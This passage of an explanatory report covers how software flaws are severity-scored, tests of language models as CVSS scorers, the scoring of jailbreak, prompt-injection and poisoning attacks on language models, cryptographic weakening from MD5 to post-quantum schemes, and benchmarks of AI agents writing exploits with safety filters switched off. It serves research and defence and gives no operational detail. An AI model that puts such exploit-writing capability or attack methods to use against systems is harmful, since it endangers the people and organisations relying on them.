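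The item scored least consistently was a missing setting that would have made it harder for cross-site scripting to steal login cookies. Of the 27 people who scored it twice, 15 changed its severity band. A missing defence does no damage by itself, so under FIRST's rules it should score 0, but only 7% of participants gave it that. Others felt that 0 understated the problem. One, scoring a server that revealed its software version, wanted a non-zero score but found the result too high, and another admitted choosing "Physical" arbitrarily to bring the score down to Low. People who choose values to reach the score they want aren't really using the scheme. Many latent AI flaws resemble the missing setting more than Heartbleed, because they matter only in combination with something else.

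The study probably overstates how much finished scores vary, although published scores often conflict too. The researchers chose metrics known to cause arguments, and participants had only a paragraph about each flaw. At work they usually know more, and they said about ten people are involved in a typical assessment.

### Two official scores for one flaw

*From CVSS to RBVM* (Kaminsky, 2025) cites a 2023 VulnCheck study which found that 20% of the flaws in the NVD had two CVSS version 3 scores from different sources, and that the scores conflicted in 56% of those cases. According to the security company Fluid Attacks, the study covered about 120,000 flaws, so roughly 14,000 had conflicting scores.

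Microsoft scored CVE-2023-21557, a flaw that lets an attacker shut down a Windows directory service, at 7.5, while NIST scored it at 9.1. Cybersecurity Help's *Conflicting vulnerability scores can affect patch prioritization, researchers warn* notes that the entry gave no reason for the difference. A single metric could account for it. Under CVSS version 3.1, an easy remote attack that only shuts a server down scores 7.5, and adding a High loss of confidentiality raises the score to 9.1. Many organisations treat 9.0 as the threshold for emergency patching.

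The NVD's audits of scores submitted by other bodies show where some of the conflicts come from. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Spanish National Cybersecurity Institute, S.A. (INCIBE)* (2024), NIST's analysts and INCIBE agreed on 72.8% of metric values. For one flaw, INCIBE had decided that the attacker needed local access, an account and a user's help. The NVD analyst found no evidence that an account or a user's help was needed, and chose Network as the attack vector "due to lack of available information". If Scope was Unchanged, those three differences add about 2.5 points. INCIBE may well have known more about the flaw, and the NVD scored it higher because its policy is to assume the worst when information is missing.

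Scorers also have different interests. Kaminsky notes that a vendor may assume customers follow its recommended setup, while a researcher may consider how organisations really configure the product. Both views are defensible, but each suits the person who holds it. A low score spares the vendor embarrassment and emergency work, and a score under 4.0 keeps its customers within the payment-card rules. Researchers who report flaws to bug bounty programmes usually earn more for severe ones. Databases and companies that sell scanning tools are more likely to be blamed for underrating a flaw than for a false alarm, and a long list of critical findings also makes a scanning tool look useful. The number of conflicting scores can't show how much of the disagreement is due to these interests rather than honest differences in judgement.

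NIST has stopped routinely adding a second score, though users can still ask for one, so conflicts will become less visible even if scorers disagree as much as before.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

Suppose an image viewer opens only files that are already on the machine, and a flaw in it should score 8.4. Three analysts wrongly assume that strangers can send it pictures over the internet, so they all score the flaw 9.8. They agree perfectly, but they are all 1.4 points too high. Three other analysts disagree, scoring it 7.8, 8.4 and 9.0, but their average is correct. Adding raters helps when their errors vary in both directions, but not when they all make the same mistake.

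Wunder and colleagues found a case in which a majority vote would have chosen the wrong rule. They asked 196 participants what the Availability metric covers. Under FIRST's rules, it covers the performance and operation of the affected component, but not access to its data. Only 74 participants chose that answer, while 112 chose one that also included data.

The right score is harder to determine than the example suggests. Wunder and colleagues used FIRST's documents as the standard, while most tests of automated scoring use the official record. High "accuracy" in the automated scoring tests therefore means close agreement with whoever scored the flaw first, including any mistakes that person made.

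### Language models as scorers

The growing backlog makes automatic scoring attractive. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked them to score the eight version 3.1 metrics. They left out the CVE identifiers because models could use them to recall the published scores. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best overall. The table compares GPT-5 with a rule that always picks the most common value.

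| Metric | GPT-5 correct | Always picking the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack Vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

GPT-5 scores 84.7% on Attack Complexity, only slightly above the 83.9% from answering "Low" every time. A short description apparently gives it almost no information for judging how hard an attack is. Its largest gains are on the three impact metrics, but it also makes many of its mistakes there.

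The models tended to misrate the same flaws. All six gave the wrong Availability rating for 28.7% of the CVEs. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained programs to combine the six sets of answers, but this raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. They blame the CVE descriptions, which often omit facts such as the privileges an attacker needs. When a description lacks the facts needed for a rating, a seventh model reading the same text would probably fail too.

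Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small language model for two and a half hours on flaws from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 flaws from 2024. It got the severity band right for 69.9% of them and the whole vector right for 48.8%. A much simpler program that looks only at which words appear in the description got 67.1% of the bands right. The language model's small advantage suggests that much of the task is learning which words usually go with which NVD scores.

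The small model's errors also tended to be overestimates. It gave 20.0% of the flaws a score of 9.8, about twice the NVD's share of 10.5%, and fewer than half of the flaws it rated critical had that rating in the NVD. Of the flaws that the NVD rated low, the model also rated 11.4% low.

Models score flaws less accurately from the early reports that a security team has when a flaw is new. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, trained on NVD descriptions, on early bug reports and forum posts about the same kinds of flaws. The model's average error rose from 0.89 points to 1.31. The paper's own system, which first removes irrelevant reports and sentences, reduced the error to 0.72 about 38 days before the official score appeared. That head start is useful, but the remaining error is still enough to move many flaws into another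 severity band.

*On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scoring flaws from code fragments of at most 300 characters. The best small model that a company could run on its own machines had a mean squared error of around 7, or a typical miss of about 2.6 points. A poor result was to be expected, because a few lines of code don't show who can reach them.

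People who find flaws write much more detailed reports, but they also argue a case in them. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 such reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, for which the vendor and the finder had agreed on a vector. With the best prompt, the best models got the severity band right for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for answering "medium" every time. Every combination of model and prompt overrated the severity of at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

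Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasoning in a few cases and found that they often treated what a flaw could lead to as if it had already happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned that the attacker could use it to plant a login key. The agreed vector recorded no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating put the loss at High. The models also confused a large impact with a change of Scope. All eight misjudged Scope in one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises the computer's system files.

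When a report left out details, the models tended to assume the worst. Feng and colleagues count this as an error, but the NVD's policy is similar. How much of the models' tendency to score higher is a mistake therefore depends on which scoring rules are used.

These models are well behind the best available in late 2026. Feng and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the CVSS rules and a calculator and had it score four reports. It made no arithmetic mistakes, but it still built attack chains of its own. One report described only a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate what the finder had shown from what they claimed, the score fell to 4.2. The published human scores were further apart,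 at 3.5 in the NVD and 8.1 on Huntr.

The model may have been right. An attacker might well do what it described, and a scorer who considered only what was demonstrated would have missed the danger in several of the "theoretical" flaws. CVSS requires scorers to stop somewhere along the chain of consequences, and the main guidance on where to stop is the word "reasonable." A more capable model can trace the chain further, so better reasoning could make this disagreement worse.

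### CVSS applied to attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS to attacks on AI systems without changing it. They collected 56 attacks from research papers, eight of each of seven types. Two types were jailbreaks: those that use the model's internal workings and those that need only its replies. The others were

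- prompt injection, which slips instructions into text the model reads
- evasion, which uses small changes to the input to cause a wrong answer
- extraction of data from the model
- inference, which works out whether a text was in the training data
- poisoning, which corrupts the model or its training data.

Each attack was scored with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD averages five ratings, including damage and ease of reproduction. The OWASP Risk Rating, from a web security foundation, multiplies likelihood by impact.

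The raters were the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged their answers and questioned the models when an answer looked wrong. As a check, they had the models score nine published CVEs. Their CVSS vectors matched the official ones in seven cases and differed by one metric in the other two. The models could have seen the official scores in training, a problem Jafarikhah and colleagues tried to avoid, so this agreement is weaker support than it appears.

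Several metrics hardly varied. The Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and none affected Availability. Privileges Required and User Interaction were "none" for most. Only Attack Complexity varied much within a type of attack. Under SSVC, the recommended action was "immediate", the most urgent, for 47 of the attacks, which is little help to a team deciding which attacks to address first.

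Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing schemes are inadequate for these attacks. They argue that the schemes focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, whereas attacks on language models often cause other harms, such as misinformation or biased and harmful output. They also say that some metrics need details about the target that a general description doesn't provide, and that most metrics offer too few options. They suggest adding the attack's success rate and facts about the model, such as whether its training data was sensitive.

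Low variation is poor evidence for that conclusion. Ordinary software flaws are fairly uniform too, with 73% having a Network vector and 84% having Low complexity in Jafarikhah and colleagues' data. If eight attacks do the same thing in the same way, a good scheme should give them the same score. The final CVSS scores varied more than the metrics suggest, from 5.3 to 9.3, with 22 medium, 32 high and two critical. To show that the schemes rank the attacks badly, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of each attack's harm, which they didn't have.

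The scores aren't fully reliable either. Four of the 56 don't match their own vectors under the version 3.1 formula. For example, two jailbreaks listed at 7.2 should score 5.8, and one listed at 5.4 should score 3.7. Averaging three sets of answers may have caused some of the mismatches. The raters also weren't independent of the researchers. To correct misunderstandings, the researchers asked GPT-4o a leading question, whether certain jailbreaks affect integrity "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings", and it then changed its answer.

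The inconsistent integrity ratings are better evidence against using CVSS unchanged than the lack of variation. All eight jailbreaks that use the model's internals got a High rating for loss of integrity. Of the eight that need only its replies, three got High, two Low and three None. Both groups do much the same thing, making a model produce text its developer has forbidden. In a server, a loss of integrity means an attacker has altered data. A jailbreak usually alters nothing, so raters have to invent a meaning for the metric, and different raters will invent different ones. More training for raters or a longer prompt would not fix that, because FIRST has no rule for jailbreaks.

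The vectors also leave out what the jailbroken model can do, so a jailbreak's CVSS score would not rise if the developer put a more capable model behind the same safeguard.

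## Cryptographic weaknesses graded against future attackers

CVSS assumes present-day attackers. Cryptographers also have to consider future ones, because some secrets must last for decades and computers get faster in the meantime. They therefore describe a weakness by how much computing an attacker needs to exploit it, then try to estimate when somebody will have that much.

### Hash functions and the cost of a collision

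A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one letter gives a completely different one, so software uses digests to identify files. When someone signs a contract digitally, the program signs only the contract's digest.

A collision is a pair of different files with the same digest. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than digests, but with a good hash function, finding one takes too much computation to be practical. An attacker who finds a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one can get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

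The simplest way to find a collision is trial and error, hashing files until two digests match. If the digest has n bits (binary digits), this takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, has 128-bit digests, so a collision takes about 2^64 attempts. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, has 160-bit digests and takes about 2^80. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work. Cryptographers call a hash function broken once someone finds a faster method than trial and error, even if that method still takes too much computation to run.

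The last column of this table assumes a single machine that computes a billion hashes a second, which is slower than a modern graphics card.

| Function | Year | Way of finding a collision | Computations | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | Trial and error | 2^64 | 585 years |
| MD5 | 2004 | First real collisions | 2^39 | 9 minutes |
| MD5 | 2008 | Forged certificate | About 2^50 | 13 days |
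| MD5 | 2012 | Flame malware | About 2^47 | 39 hours |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | Trial and error | 2^80 | 38 million years |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | Attack on paper | 2^69 | 19,000 years |
| SHA-1 | 2017 | First real collision | 2^63 | 290 years |

The 2008 and 2012 attacks took more computation than the 2004 one because they produced collisions between two files that began differently, in ways the attacker had chosen.

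### MD5 and sixteen years of warning

MD5 works through a file in blocks and mixes each block into a running value. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin, a German cryptographer, found a collision in the mixing step within hours on a desktop PC. It was not a collision in MD5 itself, because he had chosen the starting value, which MD5 doesn't allow. Dobbertin still advised designers to stop choosing MD5 for signatures. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a company co-founded by MD5's designer, Ronald Rivest, gave the same advice for new products but told customers that existing signatures were not at risk. That was accurate at the time, but RSA Laboratories gave companies already using MD5 no date by which to stop.

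In August 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced real collisions, which took about an hour to find on a large IBM computer. The colliding files were meaningless data, so one could still doubt that anyone could forge something useful. By 2006 another researcher could find such pairs in about a minute on a laptop.

Seven researchers presented a forged certificate on 30 December 2008. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities, has signed the site's certificate. The researchers had surveyed 30,000 certificates and found about 9,000 signed with MD5, nearly all by one authority, RapidSSL. They used a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles for a day or two to make two certificates with the same MD5 hash. RapidSSL signed the first, which was for an ordinary website, and its signature was also valid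 for the second, which made its holder a certificate authority able to vouch for a fake copy of any site.

RapidSSL's owner stopped using MD5 the same day, and CERT/CC declared MD5 unsuitable for any further use. But Microsoft told customers that the news did not significantly raise their risk, because the researchers had withheld the details needed to repeat the attack.

In 2012 security companies found Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread inside a network by posing as Microsoft's Windows update service, using a forged Microsoft certificate dated February 2010. Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, showed that Flame's makers had used an unpublished MD5 collision method. Microsoft had left MD5 in use in a licensing service whose certificates Windows also accepted for signing software. In 2008 it had wrongly assumed that all the existing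 research had been published.

MD5 was retired late. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, ruled it out for signatures in 2011, and Mozilla stopped accepting new MD5 certificates the same year. Microsoft released an update that blocked them in February 2014, nearly ten years after Wang's collisions.

### SHA-1 and a retirement that came in time

In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack on SHA-1 that needed 2^69 computations, about 2,000 times fewer than trial and error. Schneier estimated that a machine that could run the attack in 56 hours would cost $25 million to $38 million. He quoted Jon Callas of the encryption company PGP as saying, "It's time to walk, but not run, to the fire exits." Schneier also told ordinary users not to panic.

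In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, a deadline it later extended to the end of 2013. The commercial web moved more slowly, although it had a forecast of attack costs from 2012, when Schneier published a calculation by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel. Based on an improved attack and the falling price of rented computers, Walker estimated that one SHA-1 collision would cost $2.77 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. He concluded that organised crime could afford it by 2018.

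Browser makers set their dates for dropping SHA-1 accordingly. Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates for websites from 2017, and Google's Chrome began showing warnings in late 2014. Certificate authorities agreed to stop issuing them from January 2016, but in 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest, proposed another year. The proposal was dropped after Stevens and two colleagues found a collision in SHA-1's mixing step, the same kind of result Dobbertin had for MD5, and estimated that a full collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000.

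Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. On 23 February, Stevens and researchers at Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. The work took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one processor and 110 years on one graphics card. Within a day the files broke the code archive of WebKit, a browser project, because the archive's software assumed that files with the same digest were identical. There is no public record of criminals using a SHA-1 collision. As with Spectre, nobody can tell how much the fix contributed to this, but Chrome was already rejecting the certificates that would have been most valuable to forge.

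SHA-1 is still being phased out in less visible places. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposed a schedule for removing it from its remaining approved uses, almost twenty years after the first attack.

CVSS versions 2 and 3 have no field for the cost of an attack or the year in which it would become affordable, the two facts that everyone planning to retire MD5 or SHA-1 needed. The NVD scores MD5's lack of collision resistance 5.0 under version 2, the same as Heartbleed, and SHA-1's 5.9 under version 3.

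### Data that attackers can store

An attacker can copy encrypted data today and wait for a way to decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A forged certificate, by contrast, is useful only once the attacker can make it. The expected means of decryption is a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could break RSA, and his method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. These two families of public-key cryptography protect most internet traffic. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), nobody has yet built a quantum computer capable of breaking them.

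The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) treats the collection of encrypted data as a present risk. The NSA went further in December 2026, stating that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for later use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed this problem as an inequality. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years needed to replace the encryption, and Z the years until a machine that can break it exists. If X + Y is greater than Z, some data could be decrypted while it still needs to be secret.

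Suppose a law firm must keep each client's file secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and expects a machine that can break the old encryption to arrive in 12 years. The firm keeps sending files under the old encryption until the replacement is finished. A file sent in the first year is safe because it no longer needs to be secret when the machine arrives, but a file sent at the end of year 3 must stay secret until year 13, a year after the machine arrives. All files sent between the end of year 2 and the end of year 5 are exposed. These three years of exposed files match the amount by which the secrecy period plus the replacement time (10 + 5 = 15 years) exceeds the 12 years until the machine arrives.

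A hospital that must protect records for 25 years is in a worse position, since 25 is more than 12 even without counting the time needed to replace its encryption. If somebody copied the records it sends today or those it sent over the past 13 years, they will become readable while they still need protection. Replacing the encryption sooner protects only records sent afterward. A shop that must keep its prices secret for a year has no problem, because 1 + 5 is well under 12.

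Data is at risk if the time needed to replace its encryption plus the time it must stay secret exceeds the time until a quantum computer can break that encryption. The weak point in this calculation is the computer's arrival date. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Z. Coker, 2026) reports warnings from Microsoft and others that a capable machine could arrive within five years, while forecasts quoted by EconoTimes run as high as 20 to 40. NIST thinks that adopting new algorithms across deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. If the machine arrives in five years, even data that needs no lasting secrecy is at risk. If it arrives in 20 years and replacement takes 10, only data that must stay secret for more than 10 years is at risk. A hospital whose records must stay secret longer than that should therefore start now under either forecast, while the urgency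 for a shop whose data needs only brief secrecy depends on which forecast is right.

### Retirement dates in the United States

Post-quantum cryptography uses algorithms meant to withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out how the old algorithms will be phased out. Under NIST's standards, people may still use a "deprecated" algorithm at their own risk, but may not use a "disallowed" one.

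| Date | What changes | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys | The most sensitive federal systems |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography deprecated | Everyone who follows NIST's standards |
| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum digital signatures | The most sensitive federal systems |
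| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography disallowed | Everyone who follows NIST's standards |

The deadline for key establishment comes a year before the one for signatures, which fits the harvesting threat. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it once a quantum computer can recover the key, but they can't use one to forge signatures until it exists. Some signatures still need early attention, such as those on software for a satellite that will check them with the same built-in key for twenty years.

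NIST's final rules are stricter than its 2024 draft. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the 2030 deprecation now covers RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size. Longer keys protect well against faster ordinary computers, but they add comparatively little work for a quantum computer.

Deadlines don't guarantee readiness. EconoTimes reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed three preparatory practices at 24 agencies in 2026 and found that none had fully addressed them.

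### Three findings in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The first is on HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next set of post-quantum signatures. According to The Hacker News (2026), it reduces the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, which is within reach of ordinary computers. The estimates for the two larger versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, and both remain impractical to attack. The model found and verified the result in about 60 hours.

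HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, though they had known of the attack since June. No product used HAWK, so the withdrawal did not affect users. The other attack applied only to a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, with some of its scrambling rounds removed.

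The second finding concerned algorithms already in use. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is very hard without knowing a secret about the grid. The standards use grids with a repeating structure, which keeps keys short. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits that structure.

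The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) provided an outside grade the same day. The new attack is "quasi-polynomial", meaning that the work it requires grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed possible. In a simplified example, if an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling raises the number only from 2^64 to 2^81.

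The real attack has a far worse starting point than that example. For the smallest versions of the standards, the group estimated that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need much less computation but are also out of practical reach. The speed-up also applies when components get bigger, whereas the standards gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size.

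The group judged that the flaw posed no present danger. It thought it reasonable to expect improved attacks soon, but left open whether these would ever make the standards easier to break. It still advised organisations to keep moving to the standards, because quantum computers could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended choosing the highest security level available, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which an algorithm can be replaced quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, advised people who already used the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was the greater risk.

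*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. All of these people worked from published papers, so anyone who thought the grade too low could recalculate it.

That was not possible with the third finding. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have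 always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

Under Mosca's inequality, an attack that is years away is already urgent if the time needed to replace the encryption, plus the time the secrets must stay safe, is longer than the time until the attack.

Outsiders can't do this calculation because they don't know how much effort an attack would take. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government won't name the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. According to Tsai, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after a briefing that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. There is a real case for secrecy, since publishing more could help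 attackers. The best public evidence may be what the informed companies did with their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own replacement of old encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. The work is expensive, which suggests they consider the danger closer than the public wording implies. It is weak evidence of how close, because both companies would have had to do the work eventually and have reason to look responsible.

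### Why costs could be projected, and what the projections missed

Cryptographers could estimate when a flaw would become exploitable because the work an attack takes can be measured in a standard unit. One hash computation is the same amount of work for a student as for an intelligence agency. Researchers can run an attack on a weakened version of an algorithm, measure the work and extrapolate to the full version, without knowing who would attack or why. No unit for measuring AI capabilities is nearly as settled.

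Growth in computing power was also predictable for decades, and in 2001 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul used it to create a rule for choosing key lengths. They assumed that DES, an older cipher that takes 2^56 steps to break, was adequate for commercial use in 1982, that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Under these assumptions, the exponent needed for safety rises by about 0.77 each year. SHA-1's original strength of 2^80 steps would therefore have been adequate until about 2013, and MD5's 2^64 only until 1992, the year it was published.

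The rule is cautious because Lenstra and Verheul assumed an attacker with a far larger budget than the researchers who attacked SHA-1. Those researchers didn't complete the 2^63 computations until 2017. The caution is useful for anyone choosing an algorithm, but it doesn't help a browser maker predict when an attack will happen. Walker's prices were a better guide for that.

Hardware projections mainly missed sudden mathematical shortcuts. Wang's 2004 attack cut the work needed to find an MD5 collision by a factor of 2^25, equivalent to 37 years of hardware progress at a doubling every 18 months. The reduction from her SHA-1 attack equaled about 16 years of progress. For the middle version of HAWK, it equaled 63 years, and two rounds of review had given no sign of it. The projections also missed graphics cards, which were much cheaper for this work than the rented processors in Walker's forecast.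 The 2015 estimate was already below the price he had expected for 2018.

Arguments that a problem is hard can also fail. Daniel J. Bernstein, a long-standing critic of NIST's lattice standards, recalls on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that three leading cryptographers claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" in 2012 for a method whose proof assumed that ideal lattices, a type of structured lattice, were hard to attack. In his view, attacks have since done so much damage that no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption. Others would put it less strongly, but the lattice result of November 2026 supports the same conclusion.

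The makers of the Flame malware had a better MD5 collision attack than any published, and they used it on a signing service that Microsoft had overlooked. Even a perfect estimate of the cost of MD5 collisions would not have revealed that the service existed.

Not every algorithm weakens like this. AES has been the US standard since 2001, and before the AI results of 2026, the best published attack on its full 128-bit version saved less than a factor of four over trying every key. MD5 and SHA-1 are famous because they were broken, just as people remember the "theoretical" software flaws that turned out to be exploitable. Forecasts for quantum computers have often been too early, repeatedly putting a machine within a decade or two. Planners can allow for some of this by using a range of dates, but the range depends on how often shortcuts turn up, and that rate comes from decades of work by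 a small number of human specialists. On 3 December 2026, NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate its projections in light of what AI can now do.

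## Experiments with AI models that write exploits

Researchers have no settled measure of an AI attacker's strength like the count of computations cryptographers use, but they have a rough substitute. They test one model after another on the same set of known software flaws and count how many each can exploit. Because the flaws don't change, any change in the count has to come from the attacker, meaning the model and the software that runs it.

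### Tests from 2024 and 2025

The 2024 tests are mostly of historical interest. *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (2024) tested several models on a deliberately modified version of the Nginx web server, and OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with a success rate of 64.7%. That is far higher than most of the later figures below, probably because the later flaws were harder. Success rates on different sets of flaws are almost no help in judging which attacker was stronger.

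*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) used 40 real flaws in free web applications, all published in May and June 2024 and scored at least 9.0 on CVSS. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had to achieve one of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator, copying a secret table from the database or taking the site offline. In one version it received the NVD's description of the flaw, and in the other only the site's address and basic instructions. Each attempt cost between $0.60 and $1.70. The researchers needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the software and write an exploit themselves.

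*CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that revise their own software, collects the results on this set. Given a description of each flaw, the best GPT-4o agent exploited 7% of the flaws in one attempt and 12.5% in five. In early 2026, two other teams reported one-attempt rates of 20.5% and 25%, and OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not given the descriptions.

The jump to 90% is hard to interpret. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 flaws and the first version of the benchmark, whose automatic grader had errors. The grader counted one kind of database attack as successful whenever the attack command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. After the correction, the best five-attempt success rate for that kind of attack fell from about 57.5% to 12.5%. The other two teams had also built their own agent software, so the series doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

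The agent software can matter as much as the model. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system in which several agents, running on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, divide up the work and criticise each other's results. The system received all public information about a CVE, including any patch, and had to rebuild the vulnerable program, write an exploit and write a test to confirm that the exploit worked. It succeeded on 428 of 841 CVEs (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. A single agent given the whole job failed on all 15 flaws tested, although the full system had reproduced each of them consistently.

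CVE-GENIE's 51% success rate includes exploits that do less than take control of a machine. In the paper's main example, the exploit only crashes a program. The rate varied with the kind of software, from 73% for code libraries to 18% for desktop applications and 8% for blockchain software, where the system reproduced one flaw out of 13. All the flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized the answers. More than half of the flaws the system reproduced had no published demonstration code.

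### Seven models on 898 flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is the best controlled comparison so far. It collected 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the core of Linux. The AI agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. It had two hours and one attempt to run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret it could not otherwise reach. A second AI agent then checked that the exploit had used the assigned flaw. The main test turned off both the models' safety filters and the targets' standard defences.

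They then turned the defences back on and repeated every task that a model had solved. The last column of the table is the total cost of all 898 attempts divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per exploit, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 | $1,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 | $440 |
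| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 | $420 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 | $260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 | $680 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 | $1,430 |

GPT-5.5 exploited more than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.4. Each attempt cost about a third more, but each working exploit cost about 40% less. Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, though it had a file of instructions that the other models lacked.

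Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6 and spent much less effort, because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. Across all the runs, 239 of the 898 flaws were exploited by at least one model, so some of those verdicts were probably wrong, as Weimer's first verdict on the glibc bug was. The other 659 flaws may be impossible to exploit or just too hard for these models. Wang and colleagues can't tell which, because not every flaw has a known exploit.

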